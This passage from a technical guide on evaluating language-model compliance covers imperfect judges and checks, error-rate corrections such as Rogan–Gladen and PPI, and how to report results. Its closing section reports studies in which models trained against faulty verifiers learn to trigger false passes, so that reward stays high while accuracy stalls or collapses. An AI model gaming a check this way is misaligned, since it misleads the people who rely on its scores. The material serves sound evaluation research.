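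Some of the changes in rank mean little, because the bottom seven models under string matching were too close to separate statistically. That does not explain the rise of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained 18.7 points and went from 10th to 1st when the judge replaced string matching. The choice of ranking depends on the purpose. Pall points out that string matching gives the relevant result if a program will read the answers and needs them in a fixed format.

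### How merged categories hide a disagreement

Two checks can agree on one summary of their verdicts and disagree badly on another. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 responses to harmful requests. Each grader classified each response as a refusal, an evasion, a harmful answer or gibberish. Bin Safi labels harmful answers "comply" because the responding model did what the user asked. Under a safety policy, though, a harmful answer is a violation, so a grader that misses one makes a false pass.

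The share of harmful answers ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, a factor of almost 25. The non-refusal rate, which combines the three categories other than refusal, ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, a factor of 1.6. The table gives the counts for four of the graders. The study uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as its reference, but does not treat its labels as ground truth.

| Grader | Refusal | Evasion | Harmful answer | Gibberish | Non-refusal rate | Harmful-answer rate |
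|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 432 | 311 | 152 | 5 | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 428 | 449 | 15 | 8 | 52.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 554 | 330 | 9 | 7 | 38.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 349 | 305 | 223 | 23 | 61.2% | 24.8% |

The first two rows show the effect of merging the harmful and evasion categories. Of the 152 responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled harmful, Gemma 2 9B labelled 137 as evasion, which cut the harmful-answer rate to a tenth of Gemini's. Both categories count as non-refusals, so the two graders' non-refusal rates differ by less than half a percentage point.

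Overall agreement also hides the problem. Llama 3.1 8B found no harmful answers among 900 responses from a second model, yet it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses. Most of the responses were refusals, so a grader that always answered "refusal" would have agreed on 71.6%.

Three small graders, of 8 or 9 billion parameters, caused most of the 25-fold difference. The rubric describes evasion partly by its form, such as fiction or a general overview, and these graders may have responded to an answer's form instead of its content. Bin Safi did not change the grading prompt to test this. When the three were removed and two others added, the harmful-answer rates on the first set differed by a factor of 2.0.

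Merging categories doesn't always make a rate reliable. The two rates varied about equally among the original eight graders, by 23.8 and 23.0 percentage points. Among the seven larger ones, the non-refusal rate varied more, by 22.3 points against 12.6. Confusing the merged categories with each other doesn't affect a merged rate, but deciding which replies belong in the merged group does. For example, some replies answered the safe opposite of the request, and a grader could call them refusals or evasions. Settling such cases and reconciling the grader's separate sessions raised Claude Opus 5's non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while its harmful-answer rate stayed at about 22%.

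The eight graders gave very different rates of harmful answers, but all of them gave Qwen2.5-7B a higher rate than Gemma-3-12B. Human labels did not confirm this order. They gave estimates of 27.1% and 28.2%, with intervals of 22% to 32% and 19% to 41%, so either model could have the higher true rate. Checks that agree on an order may still share an error that affects one model more than the other.

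### A benchmark whose main conclusions held

*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) found much closer agreement between judges. Its benchmark, VSysBench, tests whether models that accept images follow constraints in a system message, the developer's instructions that precede the user's. Each of the 2,258 test cases has two versions, one in which the user's request is compatible with the constraint and one in which the user tells the model to ignore it. GPT-5 Mini scores compliance from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.8 is a pass.

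Yeo and Kim had two more judges rescore nine of the 16 models. The table shows four of those nine models, listing compliance first for compatible user requests and then for conflicting ones.

| Model | Judged by GPT-5 Mini | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% → 83.3% | 80.5% → 81.3% | 82.4% → 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% → 75.0% | 85.3% → 80.8% | 84.0% → 79.5% |
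| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% → 17.3% | 53.1% → 16.7% | 50.9% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34.8% → 19.1% | 29.3% → 16.4% | 27.7% → 15.1% |

The main finding, that compliance falls sharply under conflict for several open-weight models but holds up for the best commercial ones, is the same under all three judges. Qwen3-VL-8B loses at least 35 points under each judge, and its compliance level differs by only about 4 points between judges, so differences in the judges' errors could not plausibly explain the drop.

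The order at the top is less secure. Across both versions, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.2 points when GPT-5 Mini is the judge and by 1.0 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 is, but trails by 2.2 when GPT-4o is. Yeo and Kim acknowledge that their main judge might favour models from its own family. The scores are consistent with that, but GPT-4o is also an OpenAI model and gives Claude the higher score, so a shared developer can't fully explain the differences.

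One of the paper's secondary findings may also not survive a change of judge. The paper reports that larger Qwen3-VL models comply less under conflict, with compliance rates of 19.1% for the 2B version, 17.3% for 8B and 8.4% for 32B. Under the other two judges, the 8B version complies slightly more than the 2B version. Those judges did not score the 32B version, so the much larger drop from 8B to 32B is untested with them.

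Each conclusion in a paper needs its own test, because one may survive a more lenient rule while another partly fails. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) measures how often models choose an approach, such as acting on a preference or asking a question, that suits how much they know about the user. The main rule scores the dominant approach in a response, and the lenient rule accepts a response if any suitable approach appears in it. Moving from established to uncertain preferences lowered the score by 46.2 points under the main rule and 40.9 under the lenient one, so that conclusion survived. But a second gap, between recognising the right approach and using it, largely disappeared under the lenient rule when preferences were established.

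### What the gap between strict and lenient scores shows

For two nested checks, the gap between the scores is

lenient score − strict score = π(β_strict − β_lenient) + (1 − π)(α_lenient − α_strict)

The first term is the share of responses that the strict check wrongly fails and the lenient check rightly passes. The second is the share that the strict check rightly fails and the lenient check wrongly passes. We can't tell from the gap alone how it splits between the two.

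The two scores are certain to bracket the true compliance rate only under two conditions:

- *The strict check has no false passes,* so its score can't exceed the true rate.
- *The lenient check has no false fails,* so its score can't be below the true rate.

If either condition fails, the true rate may still fall between the scores, but this isn't guaranteed. IFEval's strict and loose scores, for example, guarantee neither bound. The adaptive-personalisation study treats its lenient score as an upper bound because the rule credits responses that combine several approaches, whatever the situation. That makes false passes likely, but the score is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the rule never fails a suitable response.

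The example of models A and B shows how to use the gap. Suppose a lenient check passes every compliant response and 20% of the others. For 1,000 responses from each model, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks pass | 680 | 735 |
| Only the lenient check passes, and the response complies | 120 | 15 |
| Only the lenient check passes, and the response does not comply | 40 | 50 |
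| Neither check passes | 160 | 200 |
| Strict score | 68% | 73.5% |
| Lenient score | 84% | 80% |
| True compliance rate | 80% | 75% |

The two checks rank the models in opposite orders, and the ranges of 68–84% and 73.5–80% overlap, so we can't tell from the scores alone which model complies more often. If model A's strict score had been above model B's lenient score, model A would certainly have been the more compliant. The lenient ranking is right in this example, but a lenient check could just as easily favour a model whose violations it tends to miss.

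The gap does identify the responses worth reading. Model A has 160 responses that pass only the lenient check, and model B has 65. A person who labels them will find that 120 of model A's and 15 of model B's comply. Adding those to the strict passes gives the true counts, 800 for model A and 750 for model B. The evaluator can therefore rank the models correctly by reading 225 responses instead of 2,000.

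This shortcut works only because the example meets both conditions. Errors that both checks make don't show up in the gap, so a small gap can be falsely reassuring. To find them, the evaluator also has to label some responses on which the checks agree.

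## Estimating the true compliance rate and reporting it

Comparing two checks can't reveal the errors they share. To find those errors, people have to label a sample of responses as compliant or non-compliant and compare their labels with the checks' verdicts. The evaluator can then use the sample to estimate the true compliance rate for the whole evaluation.

### Drawing the labelled sample

The sample needs both passes and fails, because either verdict can be wrong. The simplest method is to choose responses at random from the whole evaluation.

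Labellers should not see the verifier's verdicts, because the verdicts could sway them and the effect is hard to assess afterwards. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to detect recommendations that were missing from a catalogue, and its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. The team later relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden and reproduced 94.9% of the labels. But the second form also listed partly different catalogue entries, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of seeing the verdict.

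Labelling only the responses on which two judges disagree saves work but misses the errors they share. *ReFormBench* (2026), a benchmark of format corrections, draws its human-review sample from such disagreements and accepts every verdict on which its two judges agree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this kind of review covers only the cases where the system has already detected trouble. Shared errors may be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

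An evaluator can also label a fixed number of passes and a fixed number of fails, but then has to weight the results. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the strict check passes 722 and fails 278. If people label 100 of each, nearly all the passes and about 29 of the fails will comply. Dividing 29 by the 129 compliant responses gives a false-fail rate β of 22%. This is higher than the true rate of 10% because fails are overrepresented in the sample. Each labelled pass stands for 7.22 responses and each labelled fail for 2.78, and applying those weights brings the estimate back to 10%.

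Labelling mistakes can badly distort the error rates. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks 40 of the 800 compliant responses as violations. The strict check passes about 36 of those 40, so its false-pass rate α appears to be 38 out of 240, or 16%, when it is really 2 out of 200, or 1%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates estimated this way measure agreement with the labeller, not with the truth. Having two people label each response and settle their differences reduces the problem.

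### How many labels a check needs

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested how well models follow up to 20 instructions in one prompt, such as "valid JSON" or "at most 50 words". They used 22 instructions in all, each checked by a short program. For 19 of these programs, they compared the verdicts with 15 to 31 hand labels per program, assigned by people who had not seen the verdicts. Eighteen programs matched every label. The other, which checks for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses.

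A perfect match on 15 labels is weaker evidence than it seems. If a check is wrong on a share e of responses, the probability of no errors in n labels is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate that the sample can't rule out at 95% confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of labels contains no errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 18% for 15 labels and 9% for 31. The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of labels. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 error-free labels, and 1% takes 299.

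These limits apply to both kinds of error combined. The false-fail rate (β) is estimated from only the compliant responses in the sample, and the false-pass rate (α) from only the noncompliant ones. If 10 of 15 labelled responses complied and the check made no mistakes, β could still be as high as 26% and α as high as 45%.

Pooling the roughly 485 labels for the 18 error-free programs puts their average error rate below about 0.6%, which is more reassuring. But we can infer little about any one program from an average, as the check for named sources shows. Its β was at least 20% in the sample, because at most 15 of the labelled responses can have complied.

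The audit also found that the check for a short title had counted an opening code-fence mark as the title. Anand and Chattaraj fixed this bug and rescored the stored responses. The perfect match reported for that check is weaker evidence than the results for the other checks, because the same audit prompted the fix.

Anand and Chattaraj say that a full audit, with 100 labels per instruction, still needs to be done. They expect any remaining bias to cancel out in comparisons, but it will do so only if the checks make the same errors on every model and prompt. Their main results probably hold even if the errors differ. With 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% and GPT-5-mini 20%, a gap far larger than these errors are likely to produce. The 3.3-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash from rewriting the prompt is less certain because three programs were only spot-checked. These programs produce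 about one verdict in seven, so their errors would have to differ by about 24 points between the two kinds of prompt to account for the whole gain.

Non-compliant responses are usually harder to collect than compliant ones. If 95% of responses comply, finding 59 violations takes about 1,180 random labels. Labelling extra responses that the verifier failed helps, because most violations are among them, but the evaluator still has to label responses it passed to find the false passes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition, and the accompanying software, evalstats, does not calculate anything from fewer than 15. Those minimums keep the statistics stable but do not guarantee a precise α or β.

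### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Their method reverses the formula for the observed pass rate, q = α + (1 − α − β)π. Subtracting α from both sides and dividing by (1 − α − β) gives

π = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

In the 1,000-response example, the strict check has α = 1% and β = 10%, and the lenient one has α = 20% and β = 1%. Both lead back to the true rate:

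- *Strict:* (0.722 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.10) = 0.712 / 0.89 = 80%
- *Lenient:* (0.832 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.01) = 0.632 / 0.79 = 80%

The denominator is *Youden's J*, a standard measure of a test's quality. It equals 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than chance, so J must be above 0. If J is barely above 0, the correction is of little use, because dividing by J enlarges every error in the numerator. At J = 0.1, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

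Uncertainty about the error rates carries over too. If people have labelled 100 non-compliant responses and the lenient check passed 20 of them, the 95% interval for α runs from about 12% to 28%. Those two values give compliance rates of 82% and 78%, even if β and the pass rate are exact. The full variance of the estimate, in the version used by *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, is approximately

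[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² α(1 − α)/m₀ + π² β(1 − β)/m₁] / (1 − α − β)²

Here n is the number of verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled responses that break and meet the constraint. The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, it extends 4.1 points for the lenient check and 6.2 for the strict one. The strict check has the wider interval despite its higher J because most responses comply, which makes the estimate more sensitive to β, the less certain of its two error rates.

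The evaluator can narrow the interval by collecting more labels for whichever group, compliant or noncompliant responses, affects its width most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives an approximate rule for the split, m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1)√(α/β). Under this rule, about 178 of 200 labels for the strict check go to compliant responses, which narrows the margin to 5.1 points. For the lenient check, the best split is close to even.

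Two adjustments prevent intervals that are too narrow. When a check makes no errors in the sample, the formula sets both its error rate and the uncertainty in that rate to zero. To avoid this, the paper adds one error and one correct verdict to each count, so no errors in 15 becomes 1 in 17, or about 6%. The other adjustment accounts for related responses, such as several answers to one prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected for the errors of a classifier that decided whether two review comments were similar. It calculated the interval by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the classifier's error rates each time.

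With too few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled out-of-catalogue items for its film data, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The team kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover any of those defects because it has no detections to scale up.

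*Catching One in Five* also used mismatched units. It measured the judge's recall on patterns of failure, but the score counted individual turns. A compliance evaluation would make the same mistake if it corrected a prompt-level score with error rates for single instructions.

To decide whether a model meets a required compliance rate, an evaluator can adjust the threshold instead of correcting the score. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the required rate to the check's own scale and add a margin for uncertainty. In the earlier example, the developer requires 75% compliance. A model exactly at that level would score 67.8% on the strict check and 79.3% on the lenient one. With 100 labels of each kind and a 5% risk of passing a model that falls short, the thresholds rise to about 72.2% and 82.2%. The lenient score of 83.2% is about one point above its threshold,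 and the strict score of 72.2% is almost exactly at its threshold.

The margin of error comes mostly from the labels. In simulations with 100 labels and 10,000 verdicts, Feng and colleagues found that every practical method did worse than an ideal version that knew the judge's true error rates. Adding verdicts therefore does not make up for having too few labels.

### Working from the shares of passes and fails that comply

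The other way to estimate compliance starts from the verdicts. The evaluator finds what share of the labelled passes comply and what share of the labelled fails do, then applies each share to all the verdicts of that kind:

π = q × (share of passes that comply) + (1 − q) × (share of fails that comply)

The lenient check passes 832 of 1,000 responses, and 792 of those comply. It fails the other 168, of which 8 comply. The estimated compliance rate is 0.832 × 95.2% + 0.168 × 4.8%, or 80%.

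Rogan–Gladen assumes that α and β are the same in the labelled sample as in the evaluation, but the share of compliant responses may differ. The second method assumes that the share of passes that comply and the share of fails that comply are both the same, and these shares change with the compliance rate even when the check's error rates do not. For example, if a new model complies 50% of the time, the lenient check passes 59.5% of its responses. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 50% using the error rates from the labelled sample, while the second method gives 59% using the shares from that sample.

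*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirmed this in a simulation that held the true rate in the evaluation at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. The distinction matters whenever the labelled set has an artificial mix of compliant and faulty examples. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which includes some purpose-built faulty examples, reports recall and false rejection for its verifier but says that precision would not transfer to real traffic.

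When the labelled responses are a random sample of the evaluation itself, both methods are valid and the second is more precise. Suppose people label 200 further responses from the example's model, and 160 comply. The margins at 95% confidence are approximately:

| Method | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.3 points | ±4.6 points |
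| Shares of passes and fails that comply | ±3.8 points | ±3.5 points |

For the strict check, Rogan–Gladen is hardly better than counting only the labels. It can even do worse. According to the condition in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, if both of a check's error rates are 10%, Rogan–Gladen beats the labels alone only when the true compliance rate is between 17% and 83%, no matter how many verdicts the check gives. If both error rates are above about 15%, it never beats them. Many compliance benchmarks have scores above 90%, where the second method is the better choice.

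*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a more general way to combine a few labels with many verdicts. It takes the overall pass rate and subtracts the average difference between verdict and label in the labelled sample. If the check passes 4 percentage points more of that sample than the labellers do, PPI lowers the overall pass rate by 4 points. A refinement, PPI++, gives less weight to uninformative verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ at its best setting matches the second method in large samples, and that Rogan–Gladen is less precise than even basic PPI.

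The paper also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. It used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 human votes each, and treated 10% of the votes as the labelled sample in each of 1,000 random splits. PPI++ and the second method gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each split had fewer than 50 labels.

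*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports better results with Rogan–Gladen on an older set of Chatbot Arena votes. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. However, none of the seven judges the paper examined was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to do better than the human votes alone.

A corrected average can match the labels even if the judge is poor, because the match may come entirely from the labels used to correct it. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), calibrating judges against workers' ratings reduced the error in the overall acceptance rate to 0.1 points or less, but a constant calculated from the ratings alone did about as well.

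### Error rates that do not carry over

Measuring α and β once and correcting every model's score with them saves on expensive labels, but it can make a comparison worse if the error rates differ between models. In the earlier example, model A complies 80% of the time but scores 68% because the check fails 15% of its compliant responses, while model B complies 75% of the time and scores 73.5%. Pooling the labels from both models gives a β of about 8.7%, which corrects the scores to 74.5% for A and 80.5% for B. B's false lead therefore grows from 5.5 points to 6.

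A shared correction applies the same formula to every model's score, so it cannot change the ranking as long as J is above 0. It divides the gap between two models' scores by J, including any part of the gap caused by the check's errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a severe case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

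| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error of the raw comparison, and the true value fell well outside its interval. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but it estimated the lead at three times its true size, and its interval also missed the true value. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, low enough to expect that no method would work well.

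The paper recommends estimating J separately for each model and publishing the difference in J with an interval. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a small or uncertain difference does not make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead of Gemma when Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points.

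New versions of the same model raise the same problem. Suppose the lenient check's α rises from 20% to 40% because a new version's violations are harder to spot, while true compliance stays at 80%. The raw score rises from 83.2% to 87.2%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 85%, which looks like an improvement even though compliance hasn't changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that when two versions of an agent perform about equally well, a change in the judge's error rates accounts for most of the error in the comparison. Reusing the old correction then makes that error larger.

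Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that such changes can be large. The α of one verifier that worked without reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers became stronger. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Stronger models solve more of the hard problems, so β tends to be higher for them, as it does with the rule-based checkers of mathematical answers.

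Differences between constraints cause the same problem. If a check rarely fails compliant word counts but often fails compliant closing phrases, its overall β depends on which constraints a model tends to meet. The evaluator can estimate compliance for each constraint separately and then average the results, but this leaves fewer labels for each estimate. When there are too few labels to do this for every model, it is better to label each model's responses to the same random prompts and compare those labels directly.

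### Why high agreement is not enough

Many papers justify using a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. As with the graders of harmful answers, this figure can be high even if the judge misses many violations. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses comply, and a judge passes all of them along with 20 of the 50 violations. It agrees with the labels 98% of the time, but α is 40%, and the measured violation rate is 3% when the true rate is 5%.

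*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the agreement two independent raters would reach if they passed the same shares of responses as the labellers and the judge. In this example the labellers pass 95% and the judge 97%, so pₑ = 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 92.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.74. On a common scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial agreement".

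Another judge might also make 20 errors, but with 10 in each direction. Its kappa would be almost the same, at 0.79, but its pass rate would be exactly right. Kappa does not distinguish errors that cancel from errors that add up. Net bias can be small even when a judge makes many errors. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but these moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

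Kappa also varies with the compliance rate. A check with α = 10% and β = 5% has a kappa of 0.85 when half the responses comply and 0.61 when 95% do. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings were identical 78.6% of the time but had a kappa of −0.11, because nearly all the ratings were in one category. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for using J instead, or balanced accuracy, which is the average of 1 − α and 1 − β. Neither changes with the compliance rate. But J can't replace the two error rates, because a judge with α = 40% and no false fails has the same J as one with β = 40% and no false passes.

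Arawjo tested what happens when researchers rely on high agreement and run ordinary significance tests on a judge's raw scores. In simulations with biased judges and pass-or-fail scores, the false positive rate was about 37% even at a kappa of 0.81, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

A demonstration with real essays had a similar result. Six models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed with those of trained raters at a kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The models' scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated one topic and underrated another. PPI removed the false finding (p = 0.31), and when Arawjo redrew the sample 300 times, the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of the draws.

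### What to publish

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that use verifiers in training, and much of it applies to compliance evaluations. Under the protocol, studies report the verifier's version and settings, how it extracts the answer, the limit on output length, both error rates on the model's own outputs (with intervals), and the share of invalid responses. They also report results by category and provide the verdicts and code. Studies that use a judge add the details on its Judge Card.

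The protocol does not cover the choice of strictness. The evaluator should set the tolerance before seeing any model's score, since otherwise it is easy to choose the value that gives the preferred result. If the evaluator later finds a fault in the check, they can repair it, rescore every model's stored responses and publish both the old and new scores.

A report should state separately how many responses received no verdict. *AutoRefine* (2026), a study of judges for code, leaves out tasks on which the judge timed out or returned an error, about 5% in each run, and states this next to the results. Leaving them out doesn't bias the results if those tasks resemble the rest, but they may be longer or harder. If 5% of responses have no verdict and 83.2% of the others pass, the pass rate over all responses could be anywhere from 79% to 84%. When a large share of responses have no verdict, the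 pass rate means little. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), one scorer gave no verdict on 62.7% of cases, and the study reports no other figure for it.

For the 1,000-response example with 200 further labels, the published results could look like this:

| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, 1,000 responses | 72.2% | 83.2% |
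| No verdicts | 0 | 0 |
| False passes among 40 labelled violations | 0 (α: 0–9%) | 8 (α: 10–35%) |
| False fails among 160 labelled compliant responses | 16 (β: 6–16%) | 2 (β: 0.3–4%) |
| Estimated compliance rate, from the shares of passes and fails that comply | 80% (76–84%) | 80% (77–84%) |

The text beside the table should give the version of each check, its tolerance and the date the evaluator fixed it. It should also cover how the evaluator chose the 200 responses, whether the labellers saw the verdicts, and how often they disagreed with each other. If the evaluation compares several models, each needs its own columns and labels.

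## When models are trained or selected against the check

A tolerance that is safe for measurement may be unsafe when the same check decides which responses to keep or reward. In measurement, a few false passes raise a score slightly. But if a system generates responses until one passes, or training rewards whatever passes, the process selects for false passes along with compliant responses, so errors that were rare can become common.

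### Keeping the first attempt that passes

In the simplest case, which involves no training, a model attempts a task repeatedly and the system keeps the first attempt that passes. Suppose the check has no false fails and a false-pass rate α of 5%. If 20% of attempts comply, 1,000 attempts produce 200 compliant passes and 40 false passes, so 83% of kept answers comply. If only 1% comply, there are 10 compliant passes and about 50 false passes, so only 17% of kept answers comply. The check's results for the kept answers can't reveal this difference, because every kept answer passed.

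The share of kept answers that comply is π(1 − β)/q, where q is the observed pass rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the probability of ending up with a compliant answer after at most N attempts is

[π(1 − β)/q] × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The second factor, the probability that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling that more attempts cannot raise. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already pointed out this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers carried a penalty. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where more of the passes are false.

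How strict the check should be therefore depends on the number of attempts. The table shows the probability of ending up with a compliant answer under the strict check (α = 1%, β = 10%) and the lenient check (α = 20%, β = 1%) from the earlier example, assuming that 20% of attempts comply.

| Attempts allowed | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 32.6% | 32.5% |
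| 10 | 83.8% | 54.6% |
| No limit | 95.7% | 55.3% |

A false fail means failing the task when only one attempt is allowed, but with ten attempts it usually just leads to another try, while a false pass ends the search with a wrong answer. Iyengar found the same pattern with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, where a judge scored each code change. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had one attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which came within 0.33 points of the best choice on average, used no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

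Averaging compliance rates across tasks can overstate how many kept answers comply. If half the tasks have a 20% compliance rate and half have 1%, the average is 10.5%, and the formula then predicts that 70% of kept answers comply. But with unlimited attempts, every task ends with a kept answer, and only 50% of those answers comply.

Running the check several times helps only if its errors vary between runs. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. On MATH-500, the vote raised the false-pass rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges shared fewer errors, and nine calls raised the success rate by 1 to 5 points.

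Coding agents often select against a check without anyone designing the process that way, because they stop working when their own tests pass. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark that has agents add features to a program in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with passing self-tests passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The agents' own tests therefore barely predicted whether the hidden tests would pass. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages with passing self-tests passed the hidden tests.

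### How training changes the errors

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. A noncompliant response that passes the check gets the same reward as a compliant one.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, because a model can't learn to cause them and compliant responses still earn more on average as long as J (1 − α − β) is above zero. One model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards, but another collapsed when 30% were reversed.

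False passes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. They can make real performance stop improving (a plateau) or fall while the reward stays high (a collapse). The survey's evidence comes mainly from mathematics and from the Qwen family of models, which 44 of the 46 training studies used.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a numerical tolerance. They trained two models on sums with decimals and rewarded any answer within a set relative error of the correct one. The false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every response earned the reward, so the reward barely distinguished good answers from bad, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with an exact check.

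They then removed half of the tolerance, so the check accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. This stricter check began with a lower α, but the results were worse, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in one direction. A low error rate before training therefore does not guarantee safety.

A tolerance on a word limit is one-sided too. If training uses a 200-word limit with a 2% tolerance, a 204-word email earns the same reward as a 200-word one, so nothing discourages the extra four words.

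Egashira and colleagues also built checks that wrongly passed any response with a particular feature. Accuracy reached 85.6% under a correct check, but it stalled at 64.3% when the faulty check rewarded one feature and fell to 0.6% when it rewarded another. The feature that caused the collapse was already common before training and tended to accompany a poor method of calculation. Using a correct check on every tenth step largely prevented the plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the feature, so the faulty check's α still rose to 100%.

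False fails usually do less harm than false passes, because a model can learn to avoid them. When a check failed every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, two noisy checks had the same J of 0.3, but the one with mostly false fails led to a final score of 16.0, while the one with mostly false passes led to 14.6. A correct check led to 20.8. False fails do serious damage when no response can avoid them, such as when the check rejects every answer on a subject.

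These results support using a stricter tolerance for training than for measurement. In the earlier word-limit example, zero tolerance wrongly failed 40 of 800 compliant emails because the counter sometimes overcounted. Those errors bias a measurement, but a model in training can avoid most of these failures by writing slightly shorter emails.

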